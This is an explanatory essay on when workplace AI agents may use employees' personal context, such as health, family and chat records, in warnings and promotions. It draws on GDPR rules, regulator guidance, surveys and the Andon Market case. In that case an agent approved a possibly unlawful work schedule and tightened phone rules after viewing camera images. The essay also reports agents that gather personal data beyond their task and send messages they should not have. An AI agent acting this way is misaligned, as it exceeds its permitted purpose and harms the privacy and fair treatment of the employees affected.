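# When workplace AI agents should use personal context beyond the task at hand

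## What a workplace agent can know about an employee

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to pursue a goal. It breaks a task into steps, calls other programs to carry them out, and uses the results to choose what to do next. A workplace agent does this for an employer, using resources such as email, files and HR records. Some of its work is routine, such as booking travel, and some contributes to personnel decisions, which concern a person's hiring, scheduling, pay, leave, discipline, promotion or dismissal.

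The tools an agent needs for this work also give it access to information that is largely unrelated to the work. A work calendar, for example, shows medical appointments next to client calls. Personal context means information about an employee's life, health, views or relationships that is not part of the record the employer keeps for the decision. There is no settled answer on when an agent may, must or must not take such information into account.

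### Mara's two decisions

Mara is an invented employee, a support analyst who has started work late six times in one quarter. Her employer's agent has to say whether she should get a warning. It also has to say whether she should go on the shortlist for team lead. The agent runs with the broad permissions of the HR department and can reach the following:

| What the agent can reach | Bearing on the warning | Bearing on the shortlist |
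|---|---|---|
| Attendance and work records | Show the late starts, and how well she works otherwise | Show her results; the late starts may count against her |
| A calendar entry about her son's hospital visits | May explain the late starts | May suggest that she has little time for a bigger job |
| Her chats with the company assistant about burnout | May explain the late starts | May raise doubts about how she would cope |
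| A medical certificate in her leave file | May excuse some of the late starts | May raise doubts about her health |
| A post about union organising | Explains nothing | Explains nothing, though a hostile manager could hold it against her |

If Mara's hospital visits fell on the mornings when she was late, they are a good reason not to warn her. But a week later, the same entry could keep her from getting the promotion, without anyone having asked her whether she could do the job. The agent can't tell whether the visits explain her lateness until it has opened the entry and compared the dates, so it will already know about them when the promotion decision comes.

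### How personal context reaches an agent

Agents get personal context through the tools they can access. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) lists email accounts, internal discussions, meetings and notes among the sources that agents commonly draw on. These hold information about many people besides the user. Some agents also control the cursor and view the user's screen, so they can reach whatever the user can. Agents need this access for ordinary tasks. To book an employee's travel, for example, an agent has to find the trip in the employee's calendar. Berrick (2025), in *Minding Mindful Machines*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, suggests that agents may be most valuable on tasks involving highly sensitive data, such as managing a person's email.

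Some workplace agents now have wide access to company information. Microsoft's *Work IQ* connects the company's workplace assistant, Copilot, and other agents to emails, chats, meetings, files and data from other business systems. Its developer documentation also lists patterns of activity and communication between users, including how often people collaborate. In principle, an agent with these signals could detect that Mara has been communicating less since the spring, even if she never wrote about burnout.

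Microsoft limits each answer to what the user's identity and the company's sensitivity and compliance policies allow. Identity determines who may read an item, but not the purpose they may use it for. If Mara shares her calendar so that colleagues know when to call her, an agent working for her manager can read her hospital entry while drafting a warning. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists agents that connect to databases they don't need as an example of poor implementation, and it warns of purposes so broad that almost any use would fit them.

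Access makes stored information available to the system, and retrieval is the step that fetches it and gives it to the model. In a common method called retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a store for passages that seem relevant to the request and adds them to the text the model works from. It selects passages by matching them to the request, often by similarity of meaning, so a query about Mara's mornings may well bring up a nine o'clock hospital appointment, whether or not anyone intended it to.

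Agent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and can use in later ones. The AEPD explains that language models have no such memory of their own and that developers add it as a separate component. It may hold facts (often as a running profile of the user), past events, or rules for doing a task. Arrangements range from a single repository for everything about all users and tasks, from which the agent selects what to use, to a separate memory for each process, case and user. In a single repository, Mara's remarks about burnout are stored with her attendance figures. Activity logs are another store, and people easily forget them. When one model serves several processes, its logs can collect the requests and inferences from all of them.

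Ordinary office software is starting to include these features. In a notice to customers, Microsoft (2025) announced Copilot memory that draws on a user's past chats. General release is now scheduled to begin in mid-September 2026. itelio's *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, a copy of another Microsoft notice, describes memories that Copilot builds from a user's emails and messages.

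Information also moves when one agent hands work to another. Work IQ passes context to outside agents through the standard protocols A2A (Agent to Agent) and MCP (Model Context Protocol). Microsoft gives long-running agents workspaces that hold files, memory and intermediate outputs, so a fact that an agent retrieves once may remain in several copies. A fact's source can also get lost in a hand-off. Suppose a scheduling agent sends the line "limited morning availability until June" to the agent that prepares Mara's review. The line doesn't show that it came from a child's hospital appointments, so a rule against using family health information would probably miss it.

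HR software vendors differ in how much information their tools draw on. The review agent in Workleap's *Performance Review* gathers feedback, goals and earlier reviews, and connects to Slack, Outlook, Jira and other everyday tools. The review agent in SAP's *Exploring the AI capabilities available in Performance Management* uses a much narrower set: feedback, achievements, meeting notes and comments on review forms. That set would still include Mara's hospital visits if she had mentioned them in a one-to-one meeting to explain her late starts and her manager had written them down. Other products do more than summarise. The talent-review agent in Oracle's *AI Agentic App* flags employees at high risk of leaving and lets managers adjust ratings, while Workday's *Sana Coach* drafts reviews and identifies trends in staff sentiment.

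### Storage, retrieval, influence and disclosure

An employer who wants to keep the hospital visits out of a decision can act at four points:

- Storage: the employer can stop the system from keeping the fact at all.
- Retrieval: the fact can stay in its file while the employer stops the system from fetching it for this task.
- Influence, which is the change that a fact makes to a decision, whether or not anyone mentions the fact: the model can see the fact, and the employer can try to prevent it from altering the result.
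- Disclosure, which is passing a fact on to a person or another system: the employer can stop the agent from doing so.

A limit at one of these points does not guarantee a limit at the next. If Mara switches off Copilot's saved memories, for example, Copilot stops using them but keeps them in storage. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories Copilot saved from it, according to Microsoft's guidance for administrators. Details that Copilot infers from chat history disappear within seven days once the user has deleted every chat that contained them, or after 30 days if the user switches the feature off. According to Microsoft's help pages, removing something completely therefore takes two steps, one for saved memories and one for chat history. Users can delete a memory that comes from an email only by deleting the email.

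The employer's controls are uneven too. A company rule that deletes Copilot chats after three months leaves the memories in place. Administrators cannot restrict what kinds of information go into memory, and memory actions are not recorded in the audit log. But administrators can search and export what Copilot has saved or inferred about an employee. The memories are stored in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, which should normally keep them from a colleague's assistant, but HR investigators can still get them with an administrator's help. So if Mara switches memory off, she limits what her assistant uses, but her remarks about burnout remain available to her employer.

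Blocking retrieval of a fact does not reliably block its influence either, because an agent may infer the fact from other records. If Mara's late starts all fall on Tuesdays, a model may infer a regular appointment from the attendance record without opening her calendar. The ICO lists the unintended inference of special category data, a legal class that includes health and trade union membership, among the new risks of agents. An agent may also retrieve a fact that doesn't affect the outcome. It may open the hospital entry, find that the dates do not match the late starts, and reach the same result it would have reached anyway. The direct way to measure influence is to run the same case with and without the fact and compare the outcomes.

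The agent's written reasons are a poor substitute for that comparison, because information can influence a decision without being disclosed. A warning letter could mention only the six late starts even though the burnout chats tipped the decision. An agent could also disregard the medical certificate but reveal its existence by writing, in a report to Mara's manager, that it had disregarded one. Disclosures are harder to notice when an agent calls an outside service. The AEPD points out that each such call is in effect a partial output, and it can carry personal data without the user or the company noticing. For example, an agent that looks up the rules on leave for a sick child might include the child's condition in the search.

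### How far employers use AI for personnel decisions

Many managers report using AI for these decisions, but the most quoted figures come from companies that sell help to job seekers. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, a June 2025 survey of 1,342 US managers, found that about 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who report to them. Of the managers who used it for such decisions, 78% used it to determine raises, 77% promotions, 66% layoffs and 64% terminations. Roughly 39% of all the managers surveyed therefore used it for terminations. ResumeBuilder.com paid for the survey and ran it on Pollfish, an online polling platform. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* made the survey widely known and pointed out that a manager who uses AI to organise notes for a review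 and one who asks ChatGPT whom to lay off both count as users.

A newer survey asked what the AI weighs. For *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026), ResumeTemplates.com paid for a Pollfish survey of 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees. It found that 59% used AI to help decide layoffs and 58% to help decide firings, while 43% had at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision with no human review. Every manager in the sample already used AI for decisions about staff, so the share among all managers must be lower than the title suggests. The 2025 and 2026 surveys also chose their samples too differently for the results to show a fall.

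Among the managers who used AI for layoffs, 57% had it weigh attendance and 31% had it weigh frequent sick days or medical leave. If the sample is any guide, health-related absence already enters these decisions. ResumeTemplates.com describes the 31% as targeting workers on sick leave, but the published results do not show whether sick days counted for or against workers. A manager who told the AI to exclude medical absences before comparing attendance would presumably have given the same answer as one who used them to select people for layoffs.

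HR departments report more modest use of AI. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, based on a December 2025 survey by SHRM, the US association for HR professionals, of its own research panel, found AI in 39% of HR functions. It was used most often in recruiting (27%) and little in employee relations or talent management, which probably handle most discipline and promotion. The data are unweighted, and SHRM gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Managers acting on their own may explain part of the gap between the surveys. In the Resume Builder survey, 53% of the managers who used AI relied mainly on ChatGPT, which an HR department might not count as an HR tool.

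Public bodies have better samples, but they study the broader category of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. Much of that software involves no AI. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a representative survey of more than 6,000 managers, in a programme supported by the German labour ministry. In the survey, 90% of US firms, 79% of firms in four European countries and 40% of firms in Japan used at least one such tool. The tools covered include ones that monitor the tone of calls and emails, fatigue, and health and safety, though European firms were less likely to adopt tools that collect health information or the content of conversations. These numbers depend heavily on definitions. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, cites one survey in which algorithmic management affects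 42.3% of EU workers and another in which only 14.5% of firms use it.

There is less evidence on what agents in particular can access. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of over 1,100 full-time workers, conducted and published by Clutch, an online directory of business service providers. Most who had tried to build an agent at work had succeeded, and 49% said theirs could access employee or HR data. The same share said an agent had sent something it should not have, such as an email, and 74% said they knew exactly what their agents could access.

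### Four positions

Four answers are available to the question of when Mara's employer should let its agent use what it can reach.

- The agent should use only the information that the particular decision requires, and should not see the rest.
- The agent should consider the employee's whole situation, because a decision made in ignorance of it can be unjust.
- The agent should use a personal fact only in ways that fit the norms under which the employee shared it, as in the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity.
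- Workers themselves, individually or through their representatives, should decide which personal facts an agent may use and for which decisions.

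## The case for using only what the decision requires

Data protection authorities, and many privacy lawyers who advise employers, want an employer to define an agent's task first and then limit its information to what that task needs. For Mara's warning, the agent would use her attendance record, the rules on lateness and any explanation she offers. For the shortlist, it would use her results and evidence that she can lead a team. It would not use her chats about burnout for either decision.

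This position does not depend on the chats being false or uninformative. The objection is to using them for these decisions at all.

### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

The position draws on two rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU. Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), requires an employer to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose.

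The two rules cover different mistakes. If the agent uses the burnout chats to judge Mara's fitness for promotion, the problem is the change of purpose. If it reads her whole calendar to check six mornings, the purpose may be fine, but the agent has taken more than it needs. The word "adequate" also sets a lower limit, so minimisation doesn't mean using as little as possible. A file with six late starts and no explanation may hold too little for a fair decision.

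### The compatibility test and Mara's burnout chats

An employer may reuse a person's data for a new purpose if the person consents, a law authorises the reuse, or the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility. Suppose Mara's employer introduced the company assistant to help staff with their work, and she told it she was exhausted and asked how to cut her workload.

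The first factor is the link between the two purposes. Both concern how Mara is doing at work, but one is to support her and the other is to judge her. The second is the context in which the employer collected the data, especially its relationship with the person. Mara was asking for help through a tool her employer provided, and would hardly expect her request to become evidence. The third is the nature of the data. Remarks about exhaustion and sleeplessness probably count as health data, even though the World Health Organization classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon rather than a medical condition. If they do, the employer also needs one of the separate justifications in Article 9, even if the two purposes are compatible.

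The fourth factor, the possible consequences for the person, differs between the two decisions. In the warning, the chats might excuse Mara's lateness or suggest that it will continue, but in the shortlist they can almost certainly only hurt her. The fifth factor is safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes. These do little to protect Mara when the decision is about her by name. A firm rule that the chats could count only in her favour would protect her more.

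On these facts, using the chats for the shortlist does badly on nearly every factor in Article 6(4). The warning is a closer case, and an employer that used the chats only to excuse Mara would have a reasonable argument. Article 6(4) doesn't weight the factors or limit employers to those it lists, so two careful employers could reach different answers. Minimisation would then probably decide the question, because the employer doesn't need the chats if it can find out why Mara was late by asking her.

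### Why employees need the limit

Consent can replace the compatibility test, so an employer might ask staff to let the agent use everything. Regulators distrust such agreements. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2023), adopted by an international forum of data protection authorities, points to the limits of consent where the employer holds more power than the employee. Mara could refuse, but the people who decide whether to warn her might then wonder what she was hiding. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its report on agents, adds that explicit consent to the use of sensitive data is hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, for example because the service also works properly without the data.

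Another argument is that information collected to help people tends to end up in judgments about them. The Global Privacy Assembly lists this, known as function creep, among the risks of AI at work. It can happen without anyone planning it, because a manager with a difficult decision and a searchable store of information will be tempted to search. An agent may also do this without a manager choosing to, since the ICO warns that agents could seek out new personal information, or put old information to new uses, while pursuing a goal a person set.

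Even if the chats led to a better decision about Mara, her colleagues might learn from it to keep quiet. Employees who expect their requests for help to count against them have a good reason to stop asking, and an employer cannot lighten the workload of someone who hides her exhaustion. This effect seems plausible, but the regulators do not report how large it is.

### The H&M case

The clearest example of this drift is a case that did not involve AI. In October 2020, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a company in the H&M fashion group about 35.3 million euros for its surveillance of several hundred employees at a service centre in Nuremberg. According to Inside Privacy's *H&M receives record-breaking fine for employee surveillance in violation of the GDPR*, this was the largest GDPR fine a German authority had imposed, and only one authority elsewhere in Europe had imposed a larger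 one.

The commissioner's press release, which the European Data Protection Board republished as *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020), describes a practice that went back to at least 2014. When employees returned from even a short holiday or sick leave, team leaders held a "Welcome Back Talk" with them and in many cases recorded their holiday experiences, symptoms and diagnoses. Some supervisors also learned about family problems and religious beliefs from informal conversations. They stored some of this on a network drive, where up to 50 other managers could read parts of it. Some notes were very detailed and followed an employee's troubles over a long period. The company combined the notes with close evaluations of each person's work and used the resulting profiles in decisions about their employment.

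The practice came to light in October 2019, when a configuration error opened the notes to the whole company for several hours and the press reported it. The commissioner ordered H&M to freeze the drive and hand over its contents, about 60 gigabytes, and then interviewed witnesses, who confirmed what the notes showed. Reuters reported in *Germany fines H&M 35 million euros for data protection breaches* (2020) that H&M had admitted shortcomings. The company also apologised to the employees, agreed to pay them considerable compensation, and appointed a data protection coordinator for the site.

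A talk after sick leave can be reasonable, because a team leader who hears that someone is recovering from an operation can arrange lighter duties. At H&M, though, notes of these talks were kept and reached managers who had taken no part in the conversations. Many of the notes may have been trivial on their own, but over years they added up to a profile. An agent with long-term memory could build the same kind of profile without any supervisor deciding to write something down.

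Better security alone would not have prevented this, because managers were already using the notes before the leak exposed them. The case is weaker evidence about information that an employer collected properly and later misused, because the commissioner objected to the recording as well as the use. The press release also does not give the number of decisions the notes changed.

### What the ICO found in recruitment tools

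Software suppliers can create similar stores for many employers at once. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports on the ICO's audits of companies that develop or provide AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. The audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024 and produced 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part.

The companies did better on minimisation than on purpose limitation. Most had worked out the minimum information their tools needed, and they generally kept to names, contact details, experience, skills and qualifications. One collected no more than ten years of job history. But some tools gathered far more than they needed, sometimes by combining details from millions of profiles on job networking sites and social media. Most companies had reused candidates' information to train, test or maintain their tools, and many could not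 show that this was compatible with their original purpose for collecting it.

Several companies intended to keep their databases of candidates indefinitely. Another told people it kept profiles for one year, but it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so in practice most of the database never expired. An agent memory that updates its profile of Mara after each chat could fail in the same way, leaving her remarks from this spring available for next year's review.

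The companies took part voluntarily, and the ICO left out generative AI, so the audits covered narrower tools than Mara's agent. The findings are probably more worrying when applied to agents. If suppliers struggled to justify reusing job applications, an employer whose agent can search a mailbox will find it harder to justify reusing the emails in it.

The ICO told recruiters to give their suppliers explicit written instructions naming the data fields, purpose, output and minimum safeguards. In its later review, *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO concluded after voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers that many were probably making some recruitment decisions without meaningful human involvement. Settling the instructions early matters in such cases because nobody is there to notice that the system is using a fact it should not.

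### Guidance on agents

The ICO takes the same approach to agents, saying that organisations should not give an agent information "just because it might be useful in the future" and need a justifiable reason for the access they do give. It compares this to least privilege, the security principle that each user or program gets only the access its job requires. It suggests choosing an agent's tools and databases carefully, masking personal details, and having the agent ask a person before it opens those details.

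A less revealing version of the information is often enough. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber asks whether a purchasing agent needs a supplier's entire litigation files or just a risk score. In Mara's case, the leave system could show the agent that an absence was excused without revealing the medical certificate.

Some organisations the ICO consulted preferred to give agents wide access from the start, because context helps them perform better and personalise their results. The UK government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies* also lists minimisation and purpose limitation among the rules that have caused difficulty for organisations adopting AI. Limiting access therefore has real drawbacks, but in a personnel decision the employer gets much of the benefit of wide access, while the employee bears most of the risk.

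The ICO has not yet settled its guidance on agents. In October 2026 it opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November and will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). It asked for real examples of compatibility assessments for new purposes, so the ICO may not have many of its own (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). Employers still have to comply in the meantime. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

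The Future of Privacy Forum's *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (Gray and Rice, 2026) gives employers more specific advice. It describes an agent that arranges interviews and has access to both applicant records and email. It recommends that the employer limit the agent to the records it needs, log its actions, and prevent it from revealing one candidate's information to another.

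They also treat inference itself as a risk. Their scale runs from lower-risk tools, such as one that reads an employee's writing to suggest better grammar, to higher-risk ones, such as one that infers anxiety from the same writing and flags the employee to a supervisor as "high stress". An agent that told Mara's manager about her burnout would be doing much the same as the higher-risk tool.

Experts from Workday, LinkedIn, UKG and Dayforce, which sell HR or recruitment software, contributed to this advice. Their involvement suggests that suppliers consider such limits workable. But the advice is voluntary and leaves the employer to judge which records an agent needs.

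### Who defines the task

The main weakness of this position is that necessity depends on the task, and the employer defines the task. If the agent has to check whether Mara broke the lateness rule, the burnout chats look unnecessary. If it has to assess her readiness for leadership, they start to look relevant, and if it has to manage workforce risk, almost everything looks relevant. An employer could also try to avoid the compatibility test by telling staff in advance that it may use their chats for "HR purposes", then arguing that promotion is not a new purpose. The GDPR requires purposes to be specified and explicit, which counts against such loose wording, but someone has to challenge the wording for that requirement to help.

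One reply is that the employer should set and publish its criteria before the agent looks at anyone. Webber argues that employers must, in advance, decide what data is necessary, record that decision and enforce it. Gray and Rice recommend that people be told, by the time an AI system begins to affect their evaluation, which categories of data it uses. For the team lead job, Mara's employer could publish a short list of criteria and name a source for each. Her results would come from the support system, and feedback on her coaching would come from a form her colleagues fill in. If the job has longer hours, the employer would ask her whether she could work them. The agent would then have no reason to open the hospital entry.

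The order matters because a manager who has read about the burnout can then decide that the job calls for resilience, perhaps without noticing where the idea came from. A list that everyone has already seen makes this harder. Mara could also compare the list with the agent's log and object if the agent had looked at anything else.

An employer that publishes its criteria can still choose a bad one. The list could include "resilience" from the start, and an agent told to assess it would have a reason to look for signs of burnout. Naming the permitted source for each criterion helps if the software can restrict the agent to that source. Employment law also puts some facts off limits, whatever the employer writes.

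Fixed criteria also work better for the shortlist than for the warning. An employer can describe in advance what a good team lead does, but it cannot list every good reason for being late. A fair rule on lateness therefore has to allow for an explanation, and on the task-limited view the employer should ask Mara for it and let her decide whether to mention her son. If she says nothing, perhaps because she does not trust her manager, the agent may recommend a warning that checking her calendar would have prevented.

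## The case for considering the employee's whole situation

A warning to Mara would be accurate, because she did start late six times, but its fairness depends on facts that aren't in the attendance record. Suppose a colleague also started late six times that quarter because he kept staying up to play computer games. A rule that counts late starts would treat them both the same, and most people would think that unfair to Mara.

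Two employees can have the same number of late starts for reasons that carry very different amounts of blame. Fair procedure means treating like cases alike, and an employer can't do that if it can't tell unlike cases apart. The count is only a stand-in for what the employer wants to know, roughly whether the employee is careless and whether the lateness will continue. An agent that sees only the count can't respond to the difference, so on this view it should look further before it recommends punishing anyone. For some circumstances, such as a disability, the law may require the employer to look further.

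Asking Mara for an explanation, as supporters of task limits propose, may work worst for the employees who most need to be excused. An exhausted or grieving employee may lack the energy to argue. Another may not realise that a medical certificate in her leave file covers two of the six mornings. An agent with access to that file could find the certificate without her having to make her case.

An agent that considers the employee's whole situation could also help before anything goes wrong. If it knew about the hospital visits, it could suggest a later start on those days, which might avoid any need to consider a warning.

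### Automated discipline without context

Oliver Kayas of Liverpool Business School, who has studied employee surveillance for two decades, has described the harm that can result when algorithms lack personal context. In an interview quoted by SUCCESS, he discussed cases in which algorithms identified an employee as underperforming and proposed disciplinary action without access to facts such as a bereavement. A manager might know that the employee's father had just died, while the system had recorded only "target not met". Kayas did not say how many such cases there were.

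Some employers have automated discipline on a large scale. Tangermann, in *Amazon Used An AI to Automatically Fire Low-Productivity Workers*, describes documents obtained by The Verge about a computer system that tracked warehouse employees and fired hundreds of them for missing productivity quotas. The system did not make every one of those decisions. Even when a quota system works as intended, it can dismiss someone whose output fell in the week of a funeral.

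An article in The Conversation describes a different failure. A man named Diallo lost his job because a former manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system, and other automated systems acted on the lapse. His managers couldn't explain the dismissal or overrule it. The article blames too little intelligence in the systems, since none of them contained information about how employment works or what normally leads to a dismissal. A more capable agent might have detected that nobody had decided to let Diallo go, but it could have done so from ordinary work records. His case therefore supports giving agents a complete employment file more than letting them read about employees' private lives.

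### Why algorithmic decisions seem unfair

Employees appear to share the worry about missing context. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn’t fair*, compared how people judge the same personnel decisions when made by algorithms and when made by people. They ran four laboratory experiments with 798 participants in total and a larger experiment with 1,654 university employees. They expected people to see algorithms as reductionistic, meaning that algorithms turn a person's qualities into numbers without accounting for how those qualities fit together.

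In the first experiment, 199 working adults recruited online read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Some read that division managers had chosen the workers, and others that an algorithm had. On a seven-point fairness scale, participants rated the managers' decisions 4.92 on average and the algorithm's 4.21. They thought the algorithm took about as much account of figures such as hours worked and client billing as the managers did, but less account of leadership, attitude toward clients and potential. They also believed the algorithm considered about 7.5 factors and the managers about 6, so a longer list of inputs would probably not have reassured them.

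In the experiment with university employees, each employee read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts. The experiment independently varied whether an HR team or an HR algorithm ran the process, and whether the process emphasised numbers, such as hours worked and project completion rate, or qualities, such as leadership skills and potential for growth.

The kind of information affected fairness ratings slightly more than the decision-maker did. Processes that used qualities scored 3.58 and those that used numbers scored 3.30, while the HR team scored 3.52 and the algorithm 3.35. The two effects added up, so employees rated an algorithm that used numbers lowest and a team that considered qualities highest. Employees also said they would feel less committed to their employer when an algorithm made the decision or when the process used numbers.

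These differences are small, and all four averages are below the midpoint of the scale. Only about 16% of the employees invited took part, and the university never introduced the process. Still, the participants could imagine it happening to them, and they preferred an evaluation that went beyond numbers even when an algorithm carried it out.

These experiments only partly support considering an employee's whole situation, because the qualities in them all concern how people do their jobs. The results support telling the agent how well Mara coaches her colleagues, but they don't show whether she would want it to read about her son.

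Giving an algorithm more context also did not make it seem as fair as a person. In another experiment, Newman and colleagues described a performance review to 197 students. Employees recorded short videos explaining their achievements and difficulties, and could put their performance data in context. Either a manager or an algorithm trained to evaluate the videos then reviewed everything. The students rated the algorithm's review less fair than the manager's (3.87 against 4.35) and expected the algorithm to be worse at combining the facts into a complete picture.

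Explaining the evaluation process did not improve students' view of the algorithm either. Another 213 students prepared for a video interview that they believed could lead to real job opportunities. Some read a detailed description of what the evaluator would look for, including the quality of their past accomplishments and their tone of voice. The description did make evaluation by a person seem fairer.

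Putting people in charge made the process seem fairer in an experiment on year-end bonuses with 189 participants. When HR staff reached their own view first and could then consult an algorithm, participants found the process about as fair as a purely human one. Letting HR staff adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10% seemed about as unfair as using the algorithm alone.

An employer that wants Mara to accept its decision might therefore do better to give the relevant context to a manager who makes the decision than to an agent whose recommendation the manager can only adjust slightly. The drawback for Mara is that someone she works with every day would learn about the hospital visits.

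All of this research measured how fair a process seemed, which can differ from how fair it is. It also predates agents that can read a calendar entry and ask a follow-up question about it. Newman and colleagues left open whether algorithms could learn to weigh a whole situation, and they expected employees might react differently once such systems became common.

### The dismissal at Andon Market

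An AI agent called Luna has since managed real employees, and its best-known decision was about lateness. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave Luna US$100,000, a company card and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April, according to Pirate Wires. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, chose the stock, wrote the employee handbook and hired the staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

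For months Luna was a lenient manager. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an account in The Decoder, reports figures for Luna and for Mona, an agent that runs a café for Andon Labs in Stockholm. Between them, the two agents approved all 26 leave requests they received and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law. Employees and Andon Labs described the AI managers as "kind, but sometimes dumb", according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*

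This kindness was different from the consideration that supporters of using broader personal context have in mind, because an agent can grant every request without knowing anything about the people making them. A manager who had thought about the worker's situation might have refused the seven-day week.

One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and on one day when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna's handbook provided for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and possible dismissal if the lateness continued, but the handbook was no longer in Luna's working memory. Luna formally recorded six late arrivals and let the other eleven pass.

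According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs eventually stepped in and told Luna to make "a deep memory search" for the guidelines, then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook but did not recommend dismissal at first. TechFeed reports that it proposed only a spoken caution, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes a formal warning.

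A member of the Andon Labs team then told Luna that several formal conversations, including a written warning, had already taken place. Luna checked the full history and recommended dismissal, citing lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee in July. The case became public in August, when Andon Labs published a blog post about it and TIME published Perrigo's (2026) article, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*.

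The Star and TechFeed name the model as Claude Opus 4.8, but The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* also describe months of escalating warnings and extra training from Luna, which is hard to reconcile with TechFeed's figures. 凤凰网's *全球首例* (2026), a Chinese summary of the TIME article, reports that Andon Labs' staff held the formal conversations with the employee in person. This probably explains the mismatch, and would also explain why Luna didn't know about the conversations.

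### What the missing history changed

As Luna received more information about the same employee, its recommendation changed from tolerance to a caution or warning, and then to dismissal. This is good evidence that an incomplete file can change a personnel decision. But the missing information was the handbook and the disciplinary history, which belong in the record for that decision. Even an agent limited to its task would be entitled to both, and a file without them would probably fail the GDPR's requirement that data be adequate. The reasons TechFeed lists for the dismissal include nothing about the employee's health or family, and no explanation from the employee. If the employee had a good excuse for the lateness, Luna's recommendation did not take it into account.

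The additional information also made the outcome harsher. A fuller history can reveal an excuse, as Mara's hospital entry does, but it can also remove the benefit of the doubt. The harsher outcome may have been right at Andon Market. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that a human manager would have fired the employee much earlier.

The people who supplied the history also steered Luna, so it is hard to tell how much the history itself changed the agent's recommendation. Asking whether someone is really the right fit suggests that they aren't. Telling an agent that earlier warnings have failed, just after it has proposed a milder step, makes another mild step look pointless.

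Andon Labs then replayed the case three times with each of seven AI models. Four recommended dismissal every time. GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs did not explain why. In a later test, the older GPT-4o recommended dismissal in 20% of runs. Andon Labs concluded that the most advanced models would generally have reached Luna's verdict and that weaker ones would have been more hesitant, though GPT-5.6 Terra does not fit that pattern well.

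These replays compared models on a single case, with only three runs per model. A version in which the employee was late because they were taking a child to hospital would be more useful for Mara's situation, because it would show whether the models that most readily dismiss the employee also respond to a good excuse.

Andon Labs tested the effect of added information on hiring. When Luna looked for a replacement, it favoured an applicant whose history raised several concerns, and the models also recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 replays. After Andon Labs reminded them of what the dismissed employee had done, the models recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna could not reach any of the applicant's referees, but it arranged a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant was turned down only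 because Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference.

The applicant had nothing to do with the previous employee's conduct, but it affected how the models handled the application. Checking references is harmless and probably wise. But an agent with a long memory could distrust Mara's successor because of Mara, and the successor would have no way of knowing why.

### Looking for excuses and looking for faults

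If an employer is allowed to search for circumstances that excuse an employee, it may also find faults. An agent that finds Mara's hospital visits may also find a job interview, a long lunch or a meeting with a union organiser. The search is also likely to begin when someone already suspects her, and a manager who asks an agent to find out what is going on with Mara may not be looking for reasons to excuse her.

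Something like this happened at Andon Market, where Luna can view still images from a security camera. Claw Times, citing NBC News, reports that Luna saw an employee using a phone during a slow hour and then updated the handbook with stricter rules on phone use. Petersson said it felt "dystopian". The slow hour was a reasonable excuse for using the phone, but it evidently did not stop the agent from tightening the rules.

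Future agents may be less lenient. Petersson told reporters that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". Such an agent would have as much access to Mara's personal life as a lenient one, and might be more likely to use what it found against her.

Wide access can also lead an agent to treat like cases differently. Suppose another support analyst takes a child to the same hospital but keeps the appointments in a paper diary. An agent that searches calendars would excuse Mara and warn the other analyst. Employees would learn to record their troubles where the agent could find them, and the agent would apply the rules more strictly to those who valued their privacy. Asking both analysts for an explanation is fairer in this respect, although it favours people who explain themselves well.

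### Using context only in the employee's favour

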